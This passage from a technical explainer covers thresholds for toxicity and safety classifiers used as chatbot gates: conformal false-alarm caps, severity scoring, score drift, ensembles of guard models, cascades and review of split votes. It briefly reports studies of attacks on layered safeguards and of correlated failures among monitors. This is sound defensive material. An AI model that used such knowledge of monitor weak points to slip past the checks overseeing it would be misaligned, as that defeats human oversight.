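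F1 depends on prevalence, so the choice of threshold also depends on the share of toxic texts in the validation set. In the million-reply case, the lower threshold has an F1 of 0.31 and the higher one 0.67. On a validation set that is half toxic, the same error rates give 0.94 and 0.82. A developer who tuned for F1 on the balanced set would therefore choose the lower threshold, which has the worse F1 on real traffic.

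Tasawong and colleagues plotted F1 against the threshold for three models, using their benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so it was lower at the customary 0.5. For Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model, F1 hardly changed with the threshold, and the model flagged too much at every threshold.

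A peak that low suggests that 0.5 was the wrong threshold and that the two guards' scores were too low. The classes are balanced in the two largest parts of the benchmark, so flagging every text there gives an F1 of about 0.67. A calibrated guard would therefore reach its best F1 on those parts at a threshold of 0.33 or more. If the peak is near 0.1, texts that scored between 0.1 and 0.3 must have been harmful more often than their scores implied. Hu found a similar tendency in four dedicated guards, which raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models but could miss more harmful texts outside the areas their documentation covers.

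The finding doesn't make 0.1 a good default. Tasawong and colleagues found the best threshold using their test data, so a developer who tuned on a separate sample would probably gain less. A threshold of 0.1 could also produce far too many false alarms in ordinary traffic, where harmful texts are much rarer than in the benchmark.

### A cap on false positives

A developer can also decide what share of harmless replies the gate may block, rather than weigh the harms of the two kinds of error, and use the lowest threshold that stays within this limit, since it has the highest TPR of those permitted. The developer scores a collection of harmless texts, sorts them by score, and places the threshold so that only the permitted share lies at or above it. The developer needs toxic examples only to measure how much toxic text the gate catches.

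A cap on the false positive rate (FPR) suits a product whose users will tolerate only a limited number of interruptions. Prevalence does not affect the cap, because FPR is calculated only on harmless texts. The developer should still convert the cap into a number of replies before agreeing to it, because a cap of 2% allows 19,900 harmless replies to be blocked in the case above.

A strict cap on the false positive rate (FPR) requires many harmless examples. If the true FPR is 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 harmless texts will produce two false alarms on average, but it could easily produce none or five. A strict cap also requires scores that are finely graded near the top. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) shows one guard whose scores lie almost entirely at the two extremes, which leaves no room to tune a threshold for a strict cap. If 3% of harmless texts all score 0.999,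 the developer can either accept an FPR of 3% or set the threshold above 0.999 and miss every toxic text with that score.

Checking a reply repeatedly makes the cap harder to meet, because a harmless reply has to stay below the threshold every time. The same paper tested a guard that rechecks a reply after each sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. The developer of such a gate has to set the threshold using the highest score that each harmless reply reaches.

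### Conformal thresholds

A threshold that allows exactly 2% false positives on the calibration texts may allow somewhat more on new ones. Conformal methods correct for this and provide a guarantee. Suppose the developer has n harmless calibration texts, and k of them score at or above a candidate threshold. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the cap. The rule in effect counts the next text as a false alarm in advance. If the next harmless text comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that it is among the top k + 1 is (k + 1) / (n + 1). With 1,000 texts and a cap of 2%, the threshold may let 19 of them be flagged, since 20/1,001 is just under 2%. A cap of 0.2% requires at least 499 texts, and with exactly 499, none may reach the threshold.

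*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies this method to comments from Wikipedia talk pages in several languages. With α at 10%, the classifier flagged 70% of the toxic comments. A gate with those rates would be of little use in the million-reply case, because it would catch 3,500 toxic replies but could block up to 99,500 harmless ones, for a precision of about 3%. The guarantee caps the false alarm rate but doesn't improve the classifier's ability to distinguish toxic from harmless text.

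Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error, provided that the error only ever falls (or only ever rises) as the threshold goes up. For an error between 0 and 1 that falls as the threshold goes up, the developer takes the lowest threshold t for which

n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Here R(t) is the average error on the calibration data and ε is the limit. If the error is a false alarm, R(t) is k/n and the formula reduces to the one above.

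In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied conformal risk control to conversations in progress. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the guard's score crosses the threshold. A harmless conversation counts as a false alarm if this happens at any point, so the threshold already allows for repeated checks. One of their datasets contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, scored by Llama Guard. The other, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, scored by a small Qwen model trained on FineHarm's training data to detect harm token by token.

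The false alarm rate stayed under the chosen limit on both datasets. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs on FineHarm, but never more than 80% of those in the provoked conversations, even at the loosest limits. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the score a monitor receives limits how well it can perform.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which keeps the error under the limit for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets. This version uses a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data. Both versions assume that the calibration data and the real traffic are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information. New users, a new chatbot or a new kind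 of attack would break that assumption, and the guarantee would stop holding without warning.

A cap on the average error also treats all errors alike, although a gate's worst misses may matter most. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead controls the tail of most toxic replies. One of its measures, the conditional value at risk, is the average toxicity of the worst replies, such as the worst 1%. If 99% of a chatbot's replies have a toxicity of 0 and the rest have 0.9, the average is 0.009, but the conditional value at risk for the worst 1% is 0.9.

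One method has the model write several candidate replies to each prompt and keeps those whose Detoxify score is below a threshold. Human raters score the candidates for a set of calibration prompts, and each prompt's toxicity is the worst human rating among the replies kept. The developer picks the highest threshold at which a cautious estimate of the tail of these toxicity values stays under the limit. The guarantee therefore applies to toxicity as people rate it, even where Detoxify ranks texts badly. With a bad classifier, however, the threshold has to be so low that the model often has no acceptable reply and declines to answer. The guarantee is approximate for a finite number of prompts, and it assumes that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the population of prompts the chatbot will face.

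### One classifier for several levels of strictness

All of these rules depend on the developer knowing which texts should count as toxic. A company that runs a children's tutor and a writing tool for adults may want to block mild insults in the tutor but only threats and hatred in the writing tool. The obvious solution is to use one classifier for both and set a higher threshold for the writing tool.

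*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FlexBench, to test this. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, covering seven kinds of risk. Hate, harassment and discrimination form the largest group among the harmful prompts, with 282 of 1,000. Annotators placed each text in one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. At the strict level, only benign texts count as safe. At the moderate level, low-tier texts also count as safe, and at the loose level, both low-tier and moderate-tier texts do.

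For each guard, the team chose a separate threshold for each strictness level by maximizing F1 on a validation set. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 at the strict level to 67.1 at the loose level, a relative drop of 19.2%. On responses, it did worst at the strict level, where its F1 was 14.8% below its best.

| F1 on prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every prompt | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
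| Qwen3Guard, built-in strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, built-in loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, threshold tuned for each level | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, fixed cutoffs | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, cutoff tuned for each level | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Part of the fall in Qwen3Guard's F1 comes from the benchmark's design. Half of the prompts are unsafe at the strict level but only a quarter at the loose level, and F1 falls when unsafe prompts become rarer. A classifier that caught 83% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones at every level would still drop from 83 to 71. But FlexGuard was tested on the same proportions and lost fewer than six points, so the proportions can't explain the gap between the two.

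A likelier explanation for that gap is that Qwen3Guard's score measures confidence, not severity. At a higher threshold, it may still flag obvious but minor violations but miss a disguised request for something dangerous. FlexGuard returns a severity score from 0 to 100, and the developer can use fixed cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 for the three levels. To train it, Ding and colleagues had a large language model grade texts using a written rubric, then fine-tuned a smaller model to reproduce the grades.

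FlexGuard had an advantage on FlexBench because the benchmark's annotators started from labels proposed by a language model that used the same rubrics as FlexGuard's training data. On public benchmarks with ordinary safe and unsafe labels, FlexGuard's average F1 was 84.0 on prompts and 88.3 on responses, compared with 84.0 and 87.6 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. The severity score therefore seems useful mainly to a developer who needs several levels of strictness.

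Tuning also failed in some cases. At the strict level, Llama Guard 3's tuned threshold gave an F1 of 66.67 on prompts, the same as flagging every prompt would give. That was higher than the 48.3 for the guard's own verdicts, but a gate that blocks everything is useless. For WildGuard on responses at the moderate level, tuning lowered F1 from 77.5 to 54.5, again the score for flagging everything. Ding and colleagues' results for these two guards are therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully chosen threshold could work.

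### Moving a threshold to new data or a new classifier

A threshold chosen by any of these rules depends on the texts, language and classifier used to choose it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detectors for attacks on language models, warns that curated sets of harmless prompts can differ greatly from what real users write. If real users swear more than the people who wrote the calibration texts, for example, more of their harmless messages will cross the threshold, and the FPR will exceed its cap even though the classifier hasn't changed.

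What is acceptable also depends on the setting. Chen and colleagues note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. Readers differ too. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that setting a separate threshold for each reader raised accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for a separate threshold per demographic group. Much of the disagreement in that study was therefore about where to set the threshold, and a chatbot could address some of it by letting users choose their own.

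Toxicity scores can shift with the language of the text. Perspective inflated the scores of German tweets, so a threshold tuned on English would have removed too many of them. Hartmann and colleagues cite an error in the other direction, an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. None of Jigsaw's recommended thresholds would have caught the Hindi word.

A new classifier may need a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studies software that decides when to offer a user a hint, which also requires choosing a threshold for a small language model. Across six models, the threshold that produced 2% false alarms varied by more than a factor of three. In the worst case, a model lost 28.0 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold. Anyone who replaces Perspective with Detoxify after the shutdown and keeps the old 0.7 threshold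 takes the same risk.

On new data, a classifier's ranking often holds up better than the calibration of its scores. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, then tested them on datasets they had not seen. The models still ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones well, but even the best calibrated had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 21%. A developer can therefore often keep the classifier and choose a new threshold, which takes much less work than building a new classifier. A few hundred labelled texts from the new setting may be enough to choose it, unless the cap on false positives is very strict.

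An update to the same model can also shift its scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. The paper sets a probe's threshold for 1% false positives, then updates the language model without changing the probe or threshold. It proposes a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless texts from the original calibration, rescores them after the update, and compares the mean and spread of the two sets of scores.

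If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold for 1% false positives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation and makes the spread 20% wider. The threshold is now only (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR has risen to about 6%. A bell curve fits poorly for guards whose scores pile up near 0 and 1, so a developer with enough stored texts should instead count how many now reach the threshold. Either check also works for a separate text classifier, including a hosted one whose owner retrains it without notice. Neither check can detect a fall in TPR, because the stored texts are all harmless.

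### Why no threshold can repair a wrong ranking

Moving the threshold changes which texts the gate blocks, but not how the classifier ranks them. Suppose a classifier gives 0.92 to an affectionate message containing a swear word and 0.30 to a politely worded but hateful statement. A threshold of 0.30 or lower blocks both, one above 0.92 releases both, and anything in between blocks the affectionate message and releases the hateful one, so no threshold handles both correctly.

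Hartmann and colleagues report that no threshold on Perspective's scores gave an F1 above 0.33 against human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective was built to detect toxicity, which overlaps only partly with political incivility, so many uncivil tweets were probably mixed in with civil ones throughout the range of scores.

Separate thresholds can correct a difference in scale between two groups of texts. If German tweets score higher than equally rude English ones, a higher threshold for German will help, because the classifier may still rank texts correctly within each language. But a Hindi threshold low enough to catch the abusive word that scored 0.10 would also block every harmless Hindi text that scores 0.10 or higher.

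Classifiers rank prompts by harmfulness less accurately in Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tasawong and colleagues measured this with AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, using prompts adapted from existing English benchmarks and their translations. AUPRC was an average of 5.7 points lower in translation across the models they tested, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6. The proportion of harmful prompts was the same in both versions, so the drop reflects poorer ranking. Results were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

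The benchmark also contains texts that its annotators labelled "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The three models that Tasawong and colleagues examined often gave these texts scores near 0 or 1, mixing them in with the clear cases, so sending only texts with mid-range scores to a human would miss many of them. Separating them from the clear cases would require a different score, from another classifier or from several classifiers combined.

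## Combining several classifiers

An ensemble runs several classifiers, called its members, and combines their outputs into one verdict. If one classifier scores an affectionate message containing a swear word as more toxic than a politely worded hateful one, no threshold can block the hateful message and allow the affectionate one, but adding a second classifier that ranks them correctly might fix this. An ensemble takes more compute than a single classifier, and how much it helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes.

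### The combination rules

Suppose three classifiers score the reply about the referee at 0.83, 0.60 and 0.10, and each has a threshold of 0.5. The first two flag the reply and the third does not.

A safety gate can block a text if any of its classifiers flags it. This rule suits classifiers that detect different things, such as threats and slurs, because each can block a text that the other isn't designed to detect. But a false alarm from any one classifier blocks a harmless text.

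A gate can be set to block a text only if all its classifiers flag it. Such a gate rarely blocks harmless text, but it releases a toxic reply if even one classifier misses it.

A majority vote would block the reply, and an odd number of members avoids ties. Majority voting works only if the members define toxicity similarly. Llama Guard 4's categories cover hate but not plain rudeness, so if two of the three members are guards like it, the vote will release most personal insults, however well the third member detects them.

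Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, compared unanimous and majority voting as ways to find mislabelled training examples. Each classifier marked an example as mislabelled when its prediction differed from the given label. Unanimous voting discarded fewer good examples, and majority voting caught more bad ones, so they recommend unanimous voting when data is scarce. By the same reasoning, unanimous voting suits a toxicity gate when blocking harmless text does more damage than letting toxic text through.

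The average of the three scores is 0.51, just enough to block the reply. Averaging keeps information that voting discards, since a score of 0.49 raises the average more than a score of 0.01. The median, here 0.60, is less sensitive to one extreme score. But with an odd number of classifiers and a shared threshold, the median always gives the same result as a majority vote, because it reaches the threshold exactly when more than half of the scores do.

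A learned combiner is a further classifier that takes the members' outputs as its input. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the combined logit is

z = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃,

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the members' logits, and training sets the constant b and the weights. Training can give a poor member little weight, or divide the weight between two members that nearly always agree. The developer needs labelled texts for this, and they should not be texts that the members trained on, because the members will look more reliable on those than on new ones.

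A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on every text and a costly one only on some of them.

### Why raw scores should not be averaged

Averaging assumes that a given score means the same thing for every classifier, which is rarely true of classifiers from different developers. Suppose classifier A gives harmless texts about 0.3 and toxic ones about 0.5, while classifier B gives almost every text either 0.01 or 0.99. If A rates a text toxic and B misses it, the average is 0.26. If A rates a text harmless and B wrongly flags it, the average is 0.65. At any threshold between these averages, the ensemble gives the same result as B alone. B determines the result because its scores are more extreme, even if A is more accurate.

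The developer can avoid this by calibrating every member on the same labelled texts before averaging. If only harmless texts are available, they can replace each score with the share of those texts that scored lower, so that 0.99 means "higher than 99% of harmless texts" for every member. Voting also avoids the problem, as long as each member has its own threshold.

The average of calibrated classifiers' scores may not itself be calibrated. Suppose two classifiers, both calibrated on a collection that is half toxic, each give a text 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is toxic. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the two always give the same score, the second classifier adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. The average is 0.8 in both cases, so it is correct only when the classifiers always give the same score. The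 developer should therefore recalibrate the combined score before treating it as a probability.

### Three classifiers on the same text

How much an ensemble improves error rates depends on how much its members' errors overlap. If three classifiers each have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, and their errors are independent, all three miss a toxic text with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the "any" rule has a TPR of 0.992. All three correctly pass a harmless text with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the "any" rule has an FPR of 0.143. The "all" rule has a TPR of 0.8³ = 0.512 and an FPR of 0.05³ = 0.0001.

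A majority flags a toxic text if exactly two members flag it or all three do:

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896.

The same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.8 and 0.95 in place of 0.2 gives an FPR of 0.007. A majority vote is therefore better than any one member on both counts.

If the three classifiers make identical errors, they always vote the same way, so every voting rule gives the same result as a single classifier, but the developer pays to run three. If they share one verdict on half of the texts and err independently on the other half, the error rates are halfway between those for identical errors and those for independent errors.

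| TPR / FPR | Independent errors | One shared verdict on half the texts | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member flags | 0.992 / 0.143 | 0.896 / 0.096 | 0.80 / 0.05 |
| Majority flags | 0.896 / 0.007 | 0.848 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.05 |
| All members flag | 0.512 / 0.0001 | 0.656 / 0.025 | 0.80 / 0.05 |

Shared verdicts most weaken the rules a developer would choose to avoid false alarms. If 995,000 of a million replies were harmless, a single classifier would wrongly block 49,750 of them. A majority vote would wrongly block 7,214 if errors were independent, but 28,482 if half the verdicts were shared. Under the "all" rule, which blocks a reply only when every classifier flags it, the number rises from 124 to 24,937, about 200 times as many.

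The "any" and "all" rules trade TPR against FPR, which a developer can also do by moving one classifier's threshold. A fair comparison therefore sets the ensemble and its best member to the same FPR and then compares their TPRs. If three members make independent errors, the "any" rule has an FPR of 5% when each member's threshold is strict enough to give it an FPR of 1.7%.

### Condorcet's condition and how often models break it

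Brodley and Friedl give the general formula for a majority vote. If each of m members errs with probability e, and the errors are independent, the majority errs with probability

P = Σ C(m, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(m − j), summed over every j greater than m/2,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick the j members that err. With m = 3 and e = 0.2, P is 0.104, which is the share of toxic texts that the majority vote missed in the first column of the table.

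Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, follows from this formula. If every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. Independence here means that, for a given correct answer, one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

If each classifier is right less than half the time, a majority vote does worse than a single classifier. A classifier can be accurate overall and still fall below half on the texts that matter most. If three classifiers each catch 40% of veiled insults and err independently, a majority vote catches only 35% of them, even if each classifier is right about 95% of all texts. The "any" rule, which flags a text when at least one classifier does, would catch 78%.

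Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two members whose errors are correlated. If they miss a share m₁ and m₂ of toxic texts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same text with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two classifiers each miss 20% of toxic texts, the share that both miss is 4% with no correlation between their misses, 12% with a correlation of 0.5, and 20% with a correlation of 1. The middle column of the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding the second classifier still reduces misses, but by much less than multiplying the two rates would predict.

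Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who stack guard models usually assume that members with different designs will fail on different inputs, without measuring whether they do. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's own attacks on seven safeguards, much of the correlation between failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Measuring each member separately is also not enough. From separate measurements, they estimated that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

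Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k members whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Three classifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent votes. Kohli tested nine large language models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never bring the total above 2.6.

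The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little. Even when given the correct answers, the weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Kohli counts any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. When the annotators were nearly evenly split, nine models that all chose the less popular answer may not have been wrong in any useful sense. Toxicity labels have the same problem. However, when Kohli adjusted for human disagreement, it explained only 7% of the gap on the main dataset.

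Other tasks show the same tendency. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting study, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent votes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. The errors in an ensemble of the best available models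 may therefore be less independent than those in an ensemble of weaker models.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to toxicity verdicts, because two classifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no label always agree. For these verdicts, it matters whether the classifiers are wrong about the same texts. None of these three studies measured that for toxicity, but a developer can do so with a labelled sample. The developer compares the share of toxic texts that both classifiers miss with the product of their separate miss rates, then does the same for false alarms on harmless texts.

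### What ensembles have gained in practice

An early test on abusive language shows that a simple vote can add little. Malmasi and Zampieri (2018), in *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech*, sorted 14,509 tweets into hate speech, other offensive language and neither. They trained 16 classifiers with the same algorithm, each on a different kind of feature, such as sequences of four characters or pairs of words, and then tried several ways of combining them.

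| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 78.0% |
| Vote for the most popular label | 76.5% |
| Average probability | 77.6% |
| Median probability | 76.4% |
| Borda count | 77.1% |
| Learned combiner, linear | 79.0% |
| Learned combiner, non-linear | 79.8% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

The Borda count gives each label points according to where each classifier ranks it. Like the other fixed rules, it did worse than the best single classifier. The classifiers had all learned from the same tweets with the same algorithm, and the weakest, at 67.4%, counted as much as the strongest. The learned combiners could give weak classifiers less weight and learn which classes each classifier confused. But even the non-linear combiner recognised only 36% of the hate speech, and it mistook much of the rest for offensive language.

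The oracle counts a tweet as correct if at least one member labels it correctly. Its score of 91.6% is too generous an estimate of what a better combination rule could achieve, because an oracle over 16 classifiers guessing at random among three labels would score more than 99%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap for 15 language models answering legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. An oracle is an even poorer guide in a yes-or-no task, where it is right whenever the members disagree.

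Combining more recent classifiers can also improve accuracy only slightly. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) trained six Japanese language models to detect posts written to provoke anger. A majority vote of the best three was 84.05% accurate and the best single model was 83.40% accurate, a difference of 13 posts on a test set of 2,000. A language model had supplied the labels, and two human annotators each agreed with it on only about 75% of a sample, so a gain this small is weak evidence that the vote was better.

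The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from those whose members use different information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for catching requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compares fine-tuned language models, which read the conversation, with a probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. Every classifier and combination had a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats.

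Combining two fine-tuned language models gave only a modest improvement over either alone. Combining one of them with the probe reduced misses much more, and the scores of those two were less correlated. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits and chose the weights using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The domain is also far from toxicity. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer should look for a classifier that uses a different input before adding another language model that uses the same input.

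An ensemble can also try to find its best member instead of combining them all. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, start with a weight of 1 for each guard model. For each new text, the system picks one guard at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that guard's verdict. An external source then supplies the correct label, and each guard's weight changes to

w × e^(−η × loss),

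where the loss is larger the further its verdict was from the label, and η sets how fast the weights adapt. With their η of 0.05, a guard that makes 20 more errors than another, each with a loss of 1, ends up with 37% of the other's weight. After 100 more errors, it has less than 1%.

In a test on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with GPT-4 supplying the feedback, the system's performance approached the best guard's. The method can't be expected to beat a guard that is best throughout, because it uses only one guard's verdict at a time. It is useful when nobody knows in advance which guard suits the traffic, or when the best guard changes. Ghosh and colleagues made it switch faster when the best guard changes by adding a small random boost to the weights. They suggest collecting feedback in short phases and using the current best guard alone in between, because running every guard and labelling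 every text would be too expensive.

Benchmarks also use ensembles as evaluators. *AILuminate* (2025), the safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, built its evaluator from guard models and general-purpose language models, and the candidates included Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. If a product under test uses one of the evaluator's members as its gate, the evaluator is no longer fully held out, and the other members offset this only to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of the shared member.

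### Cascades

In a cascade, the saving depends on how many texts the cheap classifier passes on. If it costs c₁ per text, the costly one costs c₂, and a share q of texts goes to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

In the simplest design, the classifier that uses less compute runs first, releases texts with low scores and sends the rest to the second stage. It never blocks a reply by itself, so its developer can give it a low threshold and accept many false alarms. But the second stage can't catch toxic replies that the first has already released. If the first stage sends on 95% of toxic replies, the cascade can catch at most 95%.

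A cascade can also have two thresholds. The first classifier releases texts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and passes only the rest to the second classifier. This saves more compute, but if the first classifier wrongly gives a harmless reply a score above the upper threshold, the reply is blocked without a second check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this design at Google DeepMind on prompts requesting help with cyberattacks, using a probe as the first classifier and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second.

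The cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Gemini increased the error, which means that the probe was right about some prompts that Gemini got wrong. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, so a developer with other priorities would need different thresholds.

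Doubtful texts can be common. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a cascade that sends a text to the next stage when its score falls within a margin of the threshold. For toxicity, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around it covers every score from 0 to 0.30, the range where a classifier puts most harmless texts. The cascade sent most of the texts to its slowest stage, and the average delay rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds when the margin widened from 0.05 to 0.15. Guards whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 have the opposite problem. They send few texts onward, and many of their errors have scores too far from the threshold to be checked again.

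Anthropic's production cascade shows how much computing the simple design can save. Cunningham and colleagues first used a language model as the first stage, which needed about a third as much computing as the second. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, so the cascade used on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computing needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that. They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which needs almost no extra computing because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already made. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cut computing by a further factor of eight. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system would take roughly 1% more computing.

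For texts that reach the second stage, the final score combines both classifiers:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries and doesn't report whether the flagged ones were harmful. Harmful queries are a tiny part of the traffic, so the false positive rate can hardly be above 0.05% and may be lower.

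Anthropic compares this figure with 0.38% for the system it published a year earlier. In the same paper, the version with a language model as its first stage flagged 0.036%, so the probe greatly reduced the compute the cascade needs but didn't reduce refusals. The version with the probe resisted attacks by paid testers better than any earlier version.

A toxicity gate would probably have to send on a larger share of its traffic for further checking than a gate for content about weapons of mass destruction. Few conversations come near that subject, whereas swearing, quarrels and quoted insults are common, and a lightweight classifier is likely to give many of them borderline scores.

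### When the members disagree

The number of classifiers that flag a reply gives more information than the final verdict alone. The table shows how a million replies, 5,000 of them toxic, would be distributed by vote count if the three classifiers from the worked case made errors independently.

| Members that flag | Toxic replies | Harmless replies | Share that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2,560 | 124 | 95% |
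| Two | 1,920 | 7,089 | 21% |
| One | 480 | 134,698 | 0.4% |
| None | 40 | 853,088 | less than 0.01% |

Human review of every split vote would cover 144,187 replies, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewing only the replies with two flags would reduce that to 9,009, about a fifth of them toxic. A chatbot can also generate a new reply after a split vote and block only replies that every classifier flags, which requires no human review.

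A reviewer who sees only split votes will miss the errors that all the classifiers share. If the classifiers gave one shared verdict on half of the texts, they would unanimously flag 24,937 harmless replies and release 520 toxic ones. In Kohli's main test, unanimous panels were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The developer should also review a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

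Another option is to add a third label like Qwen3Guard's "controversial", which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as a way to accommodate different tolerances for risk. An ensemble can produce a similar label from its votes, for example when one or two of three members flag a text. The gate still has to release or block texts with this label, which is why Qwen3Guard needs its strict and loose modes.

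Human reviewers disagree as well, so a single reviewer may not settle a doubtful case. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for volunteer Reddit moderators that sends selected comments to a panel. A language model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote on a new comment, and recommends a panel if the moderators are likely to disagree.

The team simulated this with about 16,000 comments that the model had not trained on, each rated for toxicity by five people. One randomly chosen rater made the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The team then compared the outcome with the majority of all five. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels brought the decisions almost as close to that majority as sending every comment.

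The best way to choose those comments was to pick the ones where the first rater's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement did not make decisions more consistent. When raters are almost evenly divided, an extra opinion is about as likely to come from the minority as from the majority, so a panel of three often reaches a different verdict from the full group. Choosing by predicted disagreement did reveal more disagreements, which can help a team clarify its rules.

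A harder test used a real rule against rudeness from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, with 3,280 training labels from paid participants and 200 test comments. About 60% of comments had to go to panels to get nearly the full benefit. The model and the participants both predicted disagreement with 62% accuracy. A new service with few past decisions will probably see a figure closer to this 60% than to the 30%.

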